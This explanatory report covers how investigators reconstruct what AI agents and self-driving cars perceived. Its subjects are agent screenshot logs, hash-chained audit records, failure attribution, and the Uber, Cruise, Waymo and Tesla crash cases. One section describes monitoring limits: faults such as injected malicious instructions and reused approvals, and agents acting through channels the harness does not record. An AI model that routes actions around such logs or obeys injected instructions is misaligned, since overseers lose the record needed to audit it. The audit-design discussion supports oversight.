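An auditor should also work from the original run folder, because EchoPath can drop exploratory or redundant steps when it turns a successful run into a reusable procedure. The dropped steps might include an agent opening the wrong file and closing it again, which could matter a great deal in an investigation even though it isn't needed to repeat the task.

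### What happens between screenshots

*Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports that agents typically take one screenshot every 3 to 5 seconds. If an agent takes one every four seconds, it has about an even chance of missing a notification that lasts two seconds. These agents also receive no sound.

Li and Shi built an extra layer that samples the screen about three times a second between steps and keeps up to five of the frames. It skips a frame if fewer than 1 percent of the pixels have changed since the last one it kept. It also transcribes speech and has the model write a short description of anything new on the screen, which stays in the prompt after the harness drops the image.

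The evaluation used 100 browser tasks that depend on moving or spoken content. In one, customer reviews appeared one at a time in rotation, and the agent had to count how many contained the word "excellent". In another, a speaker in an online meeting announced a new launch date that the agent had to enter in a form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 38 of the 100 tasks with ordinary screenshots and 82 with the full system. In two repeat runs with the full system, it completed 78 and 76.

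Much of that gain did not come from the extra frames. A better-organised prompt with a list of the page's elements raised the score by 19 points without capturing anything more. Adding the frames raised it by 1 more point, speech transcripts by 6, and the model's written descriptions by 18. When the model also described the frames, they added about 10 points. With Gemini 3 Flash, the frames lowered the score by 12 points, apparently because extra images made its actions less accurate.

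A harness could save such frames for auditors without sending them to the model. This would recover evidence of exposure without affecting the agent, but the log would have to mark which images the model received. The sampling rule can also miss small changes. One percent of a 1280×800 screen is 10,240 pixels, while the grey warning beside "Delete" in the earlier example might cover 300 by 12 pixels, or 3,600 in total. If the warning appeared half a second after the rest of the dialog, this rule would skip it.

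### Linking the records with hashes

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has changed the log since the event. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a design in which the harness writes a record whenever information moves into or out of the model's prompt, memory or environment. The harness links these records using hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Changing even one pixel of a screenshot changes its hash.

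When a screenshot arrives, the harness writes an observation record with the time, the session and step, the tool call that produced the image, the image's hash, and the regions that a screen-reading program found in it, such as buttons. The record also labels how far the harness should trust the source and how sensitive the content is. The harness stores the image separately.

When the agent acts, the harness writes an action record with the tool, its arguments, the time, and the element or coordinates that the agent clicked. The record links to the observation the agent acted on. It also identifies the permission or approval that authorised the action and how many times the agent has used that approval.

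Each record also contains the hash of the record before it. The hash of record n is hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁), where rₙ is the record's content and H is the hash function. Suppose record 41 describes the screenshot of the "Delete" dialog and record 42 describes the click. If someone replaces the screenshot with one that has no warning, the new image won't match the hash in record 41. If they change record 41 to fit, its hash will no longer match the one stored in record 42. Removing or reordering records in the middle of the log also causes a mismatch.

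A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so a trusted copy of the latest hash has to be kept where that person can't change it. Without that copy, they could also delete records from the end and still leave a valid chain. Shah and Kathrotia assume that the harness is honest and that the agent can't modify the log. They don't try to protect against an operator who rewrites it.

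A hash chain can't reveal an event that the harness never recorded, for instance because the agent used a channel that the harness doesn't monitor. It also can't correct a record that was wrong from the start. If the harness hashes a screenshot before shrinking it, the chain will preserve the hash of an image that the model never received. An auditor checking what the model was shown would want the hash of the exact image in the request, and preferably the hash of the original capture too.

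Shah and Kathrotia tested their design on 120 normal runs and 120 runs with a deliberate fault. The faults included malicious instructions in content that the agent read, user instructions lost when the harness summarised the conversation, and an old approval that the agent reused. With the full records, automatic checks detected 98.3 percent of the faults and raised no false alarms. With only a log of tool calls, they detected 16.7 percent. The full records also made it possible to identify the exact step responsible in 98.3 percent of the faulty runs, but this fell to 48.3 percent without the fields that trace where each piece of information came from.

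These figures show that the links between records matter, but they probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers both chose the faults and designed the records to detect those kinds of faults. They didn't test any agents that work from screenshots, so the results don't show how well the design would handle a misread dialog.

The records average 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand of them needs about half a megabyte. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand full screenshots would take from hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes. Developers could save space by keeping only the hashes, but nobody can recover an image from its hash. A harness can often rerun a command to get the same text, but it can't retake a screenshot once the screen has changed.

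### Finding the step that went wrong

Even with a complete log, someone has to find the mistake, which may have happened long before any visible failure. Shah and Kathrotia cite the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 logs of failed runs by teams of AI agents. For each run, the task is to find the earliest error whose correction would have led to success. The best of the three original methods found the exact step in 14.2 percent of cases.

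Newer methods do considerably better. *FALAT* (2026) reaches 46.0 percent on logs from automatically generated agent teams and 29.1 percent on logs from hand-built ones. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reaches 52.7 percent across all 184 logs. Part of the progress comes from better models, since one of the original methods, a binary search through the log, now reaches 37.5 percent with a recent model. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network on a language model's internal activations as the model processes the log. It beats the strongest alternative tested in the paper by 5.65 points on the automatically generated teams and 9.19 on the hand-built ones.

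DeFA links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used, then traces errors along those links. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the team gave a wrong total at step 19. The table correctly listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the second agent left it out and counted the film below it instead. Because the log contained the table, DeFA could place the error at step 16. If the log had contained only the agents' messages about the table, the mistake could just as easily have been in the retrieval.

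On a separate set of 300 text logs from a benchmark with deliberately inserted errors, DeFA found the exact step 80.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.7 percent on Who&When. Inserted errors may therefore be easier to find, which is another reason for caution about the 98.3 percent in the hash-chain test. For now, an automatic method can suggest where an investigator should look first, but even DeFA picks the wrong step nearly half the time on Who&When.

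### What one product keeps

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, offers computer use as a preview feature. According to its documentation, the feature logs the type, coordinates and time of each action, and a screenshot for each step. It also logs the user's instruction, the websites and applications the agent opened, the credentials it used, and how many times it asked a person for help. A "session replay" shows the screenshots in sequence, and a separate transcript includes the agent's reasoning messages.

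This is enough to reconstruct most of what the agent did, but it may not be enough to reconstruct the input. The documented fields don't include the exact request to the model, and the documentation doesn't specify whether the stored screenshots are the ones the model received or copies from before any resizing. It also doesn't specify whether the harness takes each screenshot before the model decides or just before the click. An investigator would have to ask Microsoft or run a test, for example with a page that displays a running clock.

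The detailed logs are kept for seven days by default. Administrators can extend this period or keep the logs indefinitely, but with the default setting, the logs will probably be gone by the time a customer notices a wrong payment on a monthly statement.

Administrators can also choose to store the detailed logs without screenshots. These logs would then show an investigator where the agent clicked, but not what was there. The setting doesn't apply to the transcripts, which still include screenshots, and an administrator who chose it to protect privacy might not realise this.

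### Privacy and redaction

Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, interviewed users of OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run programs and change files. Participants consistently wanted to know afterwards what the agent had opened, downloaded and changed, and why. In response, Peng and Li built a prototype that shows a timeline of the agent's actions, the files and other resources it touched, its permissions, and any changes that remain after the task.

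Screenshots can answer some of these questions, but they also capture whatever else is on the screen. An agent updating a spreadsheet may record a patient's name in another window or a private message in a notification. The people whose information appears in the screenshots may not know that an agent is running or taking them.

In text logs, the harness can protect some personal information by replacing a customer number with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that requires a secret key to compute. An auditor can then check whether two entries refer to the same customer without learning who it is. Shah and Kathrotia point out that this doesn't work for images, because the auditor needs the picture itself. They suggest storing only part of each screenshot, storing only the differences between successive screenshots, or redacting personal information before archiving.

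Cropping screenshots or storing only the differences between them can lose evidence. A crop around the "Delete" button may leave out a warning elsewhere in the dialog. Storing only the differences preserves everything as long as the whole sequence survives, but one missing piece can make later images impossible to rebuild. It also does little for privacy, because a private message shown on screen remains in the record.

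Redaction is the most likely to remove what the investigator needs. Suppose an agent sends a refund to J. Mayer instead of J. Meyer, and the archive blacks out customers' names. The investigator can no longer tell whether the names were legible, or even that they were nearly the same. In the "Delete" example, automatic redaction would likely black out a warning that named the four people editing the folder, leaving a bar that could equally well have covered the name of the folder's owner. Rerunning the agent on the redacted image wouldn't help, because the model would be working from a different picture.

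Redaction also interferes with the hashes. If the harness hashes the original screenshot but the archive keeps only the redacted version, the hash won't match the archived screenshot, and the investigator can't distinguish an authorised redaction from tampering. If the harness hashes only the redacted version, the chain doesn't protect the original.

A better arrangement is to keep the original in encrypted storage for a limited time and give most reviewers a redacted copy. The log would contain hashes of both versions, the position of each black bar, and the type of information it covers. Shah and Kathrotia similarly recommend keeping the full content of text in an encrypted or access-controlled store, with only hashes and labels in the main log. The retention period for the originals should depend on how long people usually take to notice the agent's mistakes, which could be months for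 a deleted project folder.

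## Reconstructing a driving system's perception from its object log

The object log of a modular driving system records each object the software detects, the class it assigns, and the path it expects the object to follow. The log therefore shows, to some extent, both the system's input and how the system interpreted it, whereas a saved screenshot shows only the input. The most detailed public example comes from the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

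### The Tempe timeline

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself north at night in the right-hand lane of a lit road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, away from any crosswalk. The classes and predicted paths below come from the NTSB's Vehicle Automation Report. The speeds come from the NTSB's final accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which gives them more precisely.

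| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not on the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static; not on the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not on the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switches between static and the left lane | None |
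| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static; not on the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Static; partly on the car's path | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully on its path | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully on its path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
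| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The software had an entry for the woman throughout the last 5.6 seconds, so the sensors clearly picked her up and the data reached the software. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and for more than four of those seconds it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

The object log explains only part of the crash. A human operator was supposed to watch the road and intervene, but she looked down towards her phone from six seconds before impact until about one second before. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

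### What each change of class discarded

Uber's software normally predicted an object's path from the object's goal and its earlier positions (its tracking history), but it stopped using those positions whenever it reclassified the object. The path predictor therefore treated the woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each with little or no tracking history.

The software first lost information about her when lidar took over from radar. At 5.6 seconds, the radar had estimated her speed, but at 5.2 seconds the software treated the lidar detection as a new object with no history. It couldn't determine the object's speed and assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was.

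At 4.2 seconds the class changed to "vehicle", and the software again had no history to use. By 3.9 seconds the class had stayed the same long enough for a short history to build up, but at a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, she would have moved only about 40 centimetres in that time. The software combined this history with a vehicle's usual goal of following its lane and predicted that she would continue up the left lane, parallel to the car. Then the class changed again, and the prediction went back to static.

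The switch to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds repeated the pattern. The system predicted a path of zero length for something that had been crossing the road for three seconds. The error shows up in the sequence, but an investigator who looked only at that moment might miss it, because "bicycle" was a reasonable class for someone pushing one.

At 1.5 seconds the object was now partly in the car's lane, so the software planned to steer to the right of it. That would have worked for a stationary object, but the woman was walking to the right. Within 0.3 seconds she was fully in the car's path and the plan was no longer possible.

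It is hard to tell from the table how much of the failure came from the lost history and how much from the goals. A longer history might or might not have outweighed the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes. According to the NTSB, the software could use a pedestrian's observed speed to predict a crossing outside a crosswalk, but only if it continually classed the person as a pedestrian. Uber later changed the software to keep all previous positions when an object's class changes. That change fits the diagnosis, although Uber's simulation of the crash with later software also included other changes.

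### Whether the car still had room to stop

The prediction error mattered to the outcome only if a correct prediction would have left time to act. Uber had limited the software's braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of 5 m/s³, so the brakes took 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the deceleration limit.

A car travelling at speed *v* with constant deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. The car was doing 44.6 mph (19.9 m/s) 2.6 seconds before impact, so by this formula it needed about 28 metres to stop. The jerk limit increases this to 42 metres. During the 1.4 seconds in which the brakes build up, the car travels 1.4*v* − 5 × 1.4³/6, or about 26 metres, and slows by 4.9 m/s. It then needs another 16 metres to stop from the remaining 15 m/s.

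The recorded speeds imply that the vehicle was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash. The same calculation gives 76 metres at 3.9 seconds, compared with the 243 feet (74 metres) reported by the NTSB.

| Braking starts | Distance left | Needed at a constant 7 m/s² | Needed with the jerk limit as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 s before impact | 50 m | 28 m | 42 m |
| 1.5 s before impact | 28 m | 27 m | 41 m |
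| 1.2 s before impact | 22 m | 27 m | 40 m |

The car could therefore have stopped within both limits if it had started braking at 2.6 seconds, or, by the same arithmetic, as late as about 2.2 seconds. At 1.5 seconds it might just have stopped if the full 7 m/s² had been available at once, but the jerk limit ruled that out. At 1.2 seconds, when the software first predicted a collision, the car had too little room to stop by either calculation.

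Uber had also programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, before the software responded to an emergency, because it worried about hard braking for false alarms. The pause would not have prevented a stop at 2.6 seconds, because it applied only to situations that required more braking or jerk than the limits allowed, and a stop at that point was within both limits.

At 1.2 seconds the pause did apply, but removing it alone would have made little difference. Under the same limits, the car would have reached the woman at 30 mph or more, while its brakes were still building up. The limits mattered more. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43.2 mph in about 21 metres, slightly less than the 22 metres left. But a delay of a tenth of a second would have used up the difference, so even with full braking the car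 would probably still have hit her, though at a much lower speed.

The car also didn't need to stop completely, since she was walking out of its path. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software drove, so Volvo simulated how it would have handled 20 variations of her movement. In 17 of them, the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to get across. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it is better evidence about the braking than about whether Volvo's system would have detected her.

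### What the Tempe record leaves out

Uber supplied the evidence on its own software. The Vehicle Automation Report describes a data summary from the company and a playback of sensor and vehicle data, which the NTSB had requested and used to build the timeline. The final report calls the material a comprehensive dataset, but investigators could independently check only part of it. Volvo's control modules had recorded the car's motion separately, and the NTSB found that the two sources agreed. That supports the speeds in the table, but Volvo's modules did not record whether Uber's software had classified the woman as a bicycle.

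The table also lists only changes, and each value holds until the next one. The row from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds covers "several" switches between vehicle and other but doesn't give their number or times, so readers can't tell how long each class lasted during that interval, and therefore how much history the software had when it made each prediction. The software generated multiple possible trajectories for an object, but the table shows only one at a time. It also omits confidence scores, which might have shown whether "pedestrian" was ever a close second.

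The Vehicle Automation Report is also slightly inconsistent. According to its text, the software first classified the woman as "other", but the first classification in its table is "vehicle", from radar. The text may refer to the first lidar detection. The discrepancy makes little difference to the diagnosis, but an investigator comparing other software with this log would need to know which sensor's classification counts as the first.

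The car slowed from 44.6 to 40.5 mph between 2.5 and 0.2 seconds before impact because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction, under a plan it had generated 3.6 seconds before impact. Without the planner's record, an investigator looking at the speeds could easily conclude that the car had slowed because it detected the woman.

Video would have been misleading in a different way, because the woman first becomes visible in the forward recordings about two seconds before impact, starting with her shoes. Someone with only the video might conclude that the car had two seconds' warning, when radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night also found that visibility was considerably better than the fleet-monitoring camera's recording suggested.

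The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Every component was apparently working as Uber had designed it, so investigators would have found no leads in a fault log.

### Cruise and the pedestrian whose track was lost

The second crash took place in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

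The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines in Exponent's redacted report with material from an accompanying legal report. The table below follows his reconstruction, with times relative to the taxi's impact with the pedestrian.

| Seconds | On the road | In the taxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The pedestrian is walking near the junction | Tracking begins |
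| −7.7 | She has just entered the crosswalk | Predicts that she will cross the taxi's lane; the taxi keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | She is in the Nissan's lane | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision, but the software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | A camera captures the collision |
| −2.0 | She has not yet visibly separated from the Nissan | Drops her track; later detections are intermittent |
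| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | No braking |
| −0.41 | She is in the taxi's lane | Predicts an imminent collision |
| −0.3 | She is in the taxi's lane | Classes her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The taxi is travelling at 19.1 mph | Sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side impact |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off with her underneath | Begins to pull over |
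| 5.8 | A wheel has been slipping against her legs | Enters a degraded mode and slows down |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest | – |

The software had tracked her for more than 36 seconds before it dropped the track. It had also computed the paths of both the woman and the Nissan, so it had the information needed to anticipate the first collision, but it did not check whether two other road users might hit each other.

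"Dropped" here means that the software no longer tracked her as a continuous object with a position and a history. It still detected and classified her intermittently until 0.3 seconds before impact. According to Koopman, the taxi eventually braked because something was occupying the road ahead and the software presumed it might be a person. An unclassified obstacle could therefore make this car brake hard, whereas in Uber's software an object classed as "other" affected the plan only if it was directly in the way.

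The taxi still braked late. According to Exponent's analysis, it would have avoided her if it had started to brake at 0.78 seconds, even allowing for brake response time. This is physically plausible, because stopping from 18.4 mph within 21.5 feet takes a deceleration of about 5.2 m/s² with no delay, or about 8.3 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds.

The error with the worst consequences came at impact. The collision detector relied on tracking data from just before the crash, and that data was poor. The taxi's own body also hid much of the woman from its lidar because she was so close to the bumper. The software registered a side impact although she had gone under the front, and the taxi began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after stopping. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to pull over.

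Her feet and lower legs were visible to the wide-angle camera on the left side throughout, but it is much less certain that the lidar picked them up. The software detected the legs briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. The brief detection shows that camera data had reached the perception software, so an investigator can place the failure quite precisely, between that detection and the creation of an object that the planner would take into account.

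Wheel slip cut the dragging short. Her legs were resisting a wheel, and the software responded to the unexplained loss of traction by slowing the car. She affected the action in the strict sense of authority, because the wheel would not have slipped without her. But nothing in the software represented a person under the car. An investigator using only an intervention test could have found that her presence changed the car's behaviour, and might have wrongly inferred that the car had detected her.

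The evidence is weaker than in the Tempe case. Exponent's report is heavily redacted, and the redactions include the direction in which the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her. Koopman assumes that the missing parts don't contradict the visible ones. He also advises readers to assume that both reports present the facts as favourably to Cruise as possible, since the company was trying to regain trust after failing to volunteer to regulators that its car had dragged the woman.

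### Two different failures of tracking

Uber's software had an entry for the woman until impact but kept discarding her earlier positions. Cruise's software built a long, correct history, lost the track after the first collision, and then acted as though nobody was nearby. Both failures concern what the software retained over time, and neither would be obvious from a single camera frame.

An investigator can see the mistake directly in the Tempe log, which records the changing classes and static predictions. But for the seconds when the Cruise taxi dragged the pedestrian, the most important evidence is a missing entry, and investigators needed the side camera's images to recognise the omission.

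The two failures also need different repairs. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, but that would not help if the whole track disappears. In a case like Cruise's, the software would need to treat a pedestrian whose track disappears as still close by. Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for a remote operator to approve any further movement.

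Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise taxi, just as Uber's system had reported none in Tempe. In both cases, investigators had to compare the software's output with the scene to discover that anything was wrong.

### The freeway closures of 2026

Much less public evidence is available about more recent incidents. On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by barring the company's driverless cars from freeways.

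Neither Waymo nor the department appears to have published an account of what the cars perceived. The footage from Interstate 280 shows an officer swerving in front of the car, which is good evidence that its sensors were exposed to the patrol vehicle. But the video would look the same whether the software tracked the patrol vehicle accurately and treated it as slow traffic to overtake, or failed to recognise it as a police vehicle at all.

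The recall that followed also doesn't establish whether the software had detected the lane closure. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports Waymo's description of a vehicle that "may inadvertently enter and continue driving in a closed freeway lane", which covers only the car's movement.

Waymo gave a little more detail in an earlier recall, which it filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), after a series of similar incidents that spring. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributes the defect to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. An audit would class failing to recognise the zone as a failure of availability, and the wrong priority as a failure of authority, where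 the software recognised the zone but something else determined the action.

According to the filing, the cars in six incidents in Phoenix in April did not recognise the ramp closure signs and drove past them. For the seven cars that drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, the filing repeats the less specific "and/or" explanation. Waymo's repair improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Making all three changes was a sensible precaution, but even if the incidents had stopped, nobody could have told which change was responsible. An object log for each of the seven cars would show whether the software had detected the cones and whether it had identified a closure.

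### The Austin school bus and the remote answer

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance service the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, one of them following the Waymo, and there were no crashes.

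The car's sensors and software gave it enough information to stop and ask the right question, but the person in Michigan who answered was wrong. Because the car's action depended partly on that person's interpretation, an object log would be incomplete here even if it recorded everything the software detected.

Investigators have to ask the same questions about the agent as about the software. The bus's cameras can show that the lights and stop arms were active, but the agent could see only what appeared on a screen. A still image might have been captured between flashes of the lights, and a delayed or heavily compressed video might have made the stop arms hard to make out. If the signals were clear on the screen, the agent may have misread them, answered too quickly, or been looking at a different vehicle. The NTSB's preliminary findings don't cover what the screen displayed or how long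 the agent took to answer.

To test whether the answer controlled the car's behavior, an investigator would need to know what the car would have done after a "Yes" or with no reply. The order of events strongly suggests that the car proceeded because of the "No", but doesn't quite establish it, because Waymo's cars had previously driven past school buses for another reason.

Waymo explained that reason in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Some cars that had correctly yielded to a school bus then calculated that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November 2025, two months before the Austin incident.

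In both failures, an observer at the roadside would see a car stop for a bus and then drive past it. An auditor can tell the failures apart from the record of communication with remote assistance and the planner's reason for moving. They also need different repairs. The software update stopped the cars from prioritizing clearing the way, but it couldn't prevent a person from giving a wrong answer. To address wrong answers, Waymo might need to send the remote agent better images, ask a second agent, or keep the car stationary when the answer conflicts with the signals the car detected.

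The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. NHTSA is examining whether the 2025 update was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. Some may involve the old fault and others a remote agent's mistake. To tell them apart, investigators need to know whether each car contacted remote assistance before it moved off, which images the agent received, and what they replied.

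## Who holds the record and who may read it

In each of the driving cases so far, the company under investigation also held most of the evidence about what its car had detected. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, Tesla received a detailed record within minutes of the crash, but the victims' lawyers did not get it for more than five years.

### The snapshot from Key Largo

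On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at the end of the road. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing by the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

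The Autopilot computer then packed its records into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which draws on the trial transcripts, lists the snapshot's contents as sensor video, messages from the car's internal network and event-recorder data. The car uploaded the file to Tesla in about three minutes, and Tesla's server confirmed receipt. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, which marks a file for deletion but leaves the contents on the chip until something overwrites them. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that this is standard practice for Teslas.

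The Florida Highway Patrol had the car's computers but no means of reading them. Its investigator, Corporal David Riso, testified that when he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena, the lawyer said a letter would be enough and told him what to write. Tesla sent call logs and an owner's manual, but no snapshot. In June 2019, Riso took the Autopilot computer and the central screen unit to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

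The visit could have destroyed the car's copy. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that powering on the computer starts automatic processes, possibly including software updates, that put unlinked data at risk.

The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the data in May 2023. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes Tesla's explanation for finding nothing. When a snapshot arrives, Tesla's system normally indexes it by the Autopilot computer's identity number, splits it into separate files, and indexes those by trip number. Tesla said it searched for both numbers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. But a file can exist without an index entry, and this one was on Tesla's servers.

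In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two units from the Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested powering on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but a hacker known as greentheonly, advising the plaintiffs, objected strongly. The two sides then agreed on terms for access. That October greentheonly searched a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the chip's contents, and within minutes found the unlinked data and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

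The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately concealing the data and asked Judge Beth Bloom either to enter judgment against the company or to treat Autopilot as defective without a trial on that question. In April 2025 she refused both requests. She did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had meant to avoid producing the data, and called its conduct a "negligent failure" to find and produce it in time. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the snapshot.

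Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony from an Autopilot engineer that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy, which is still hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission that it had possessed the data all along. Electrek describes the episode as deliberate deception, which goes further than the judge's finding.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* also attributes a later finding of "willful" violations to this case. That finding appears to come from a different lawsuit, covered in Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for 'willful' and 'deliberate' violations in fatal crash lawsuit*, over a 2021 crash that killed Nicholas Garcia and Jazmin Alcala. Bolado (2025) reports in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* that Tesla repeatedly failed to produce test documents in that lawsuit, then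 supplied them in a format that made them "virtually useless".

### Two readings of one video

greentheonly used the snapshot to make an annotated video, which the plaintiffs played to the jury. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. It also plans a path straight through the Tahoe.

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that it showed that the car never warned its driver that the road was ending.

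The distances alone don't settle the argument. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds and 116 feet in 1.3 seconds. Hard braking at 0.9 g takes about 143 feet, and a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels another 136 feet first. A warning at the first detection shown in the video would therefore have come too late for McGee to stop, though he might have slowed or swerved. Immediate automatic braking at that point could have stopped the car just in time.

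Tesla's argument is stronger if it rests on what an attentive driver could see. The end of the road had signs and reflectors as well as the flashing light, and a driver might have noticed them long before the software marked the Tahoe.

The plaintiffs' argument is stronger if the car had an earlier reason to warn the driver. They contended that log data Tesla produced late would show the car's radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, which would have left room for a warning, a normal reaction and a full stop. However, a radar return is evidence only of what the sensor received, and driver-assistance software often discounts returns from stationary objects because signs and bridges produce so many. Moore also testified that the car's map data marked the area as a restricted zone for Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, and that he found no record of an alert to take over.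 In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) maintained that McGee had ignored alerts that night, but an alert earlier in the drive may have had nothing to do with the Tahoe.

The video is good evidence that the vehicle and the pedestrian were available to the software, but much weaker evidence about why the car did not brake. Tesla argued that it had designed the emergency braking only for objects in the car's lane, and that McGee's foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot. To test these explanations, an investigator would need the pedal data and the braking software's record as well as the annotated pictures.

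### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million.

Tesla then argued that evidence about its handling of the data had unfairly influenced the jury. According to its motion, Bloom had ruled that this evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages but still let the plaintiffs cite it as a sign that Tesla knew Autopilot was defective. She upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did several business groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

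The appeal mainly concerns product liability and the size of the award, so a ruling may do little to settle who should have access to crash data. The method the plaintiffs used to get the data is also becoming unavailable. greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened its controls so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

Some evidence also disappears for ordinary reasons. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Koopman advises owners to let nobody touch the car's computer after a serious crash and to document who has had custody of its memory card. In the same article, lawyer Mike Nelson recalls that insurers sold wrecked cars for salvage and the parts ended up all over North America.

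### What Cruise showed its regulators

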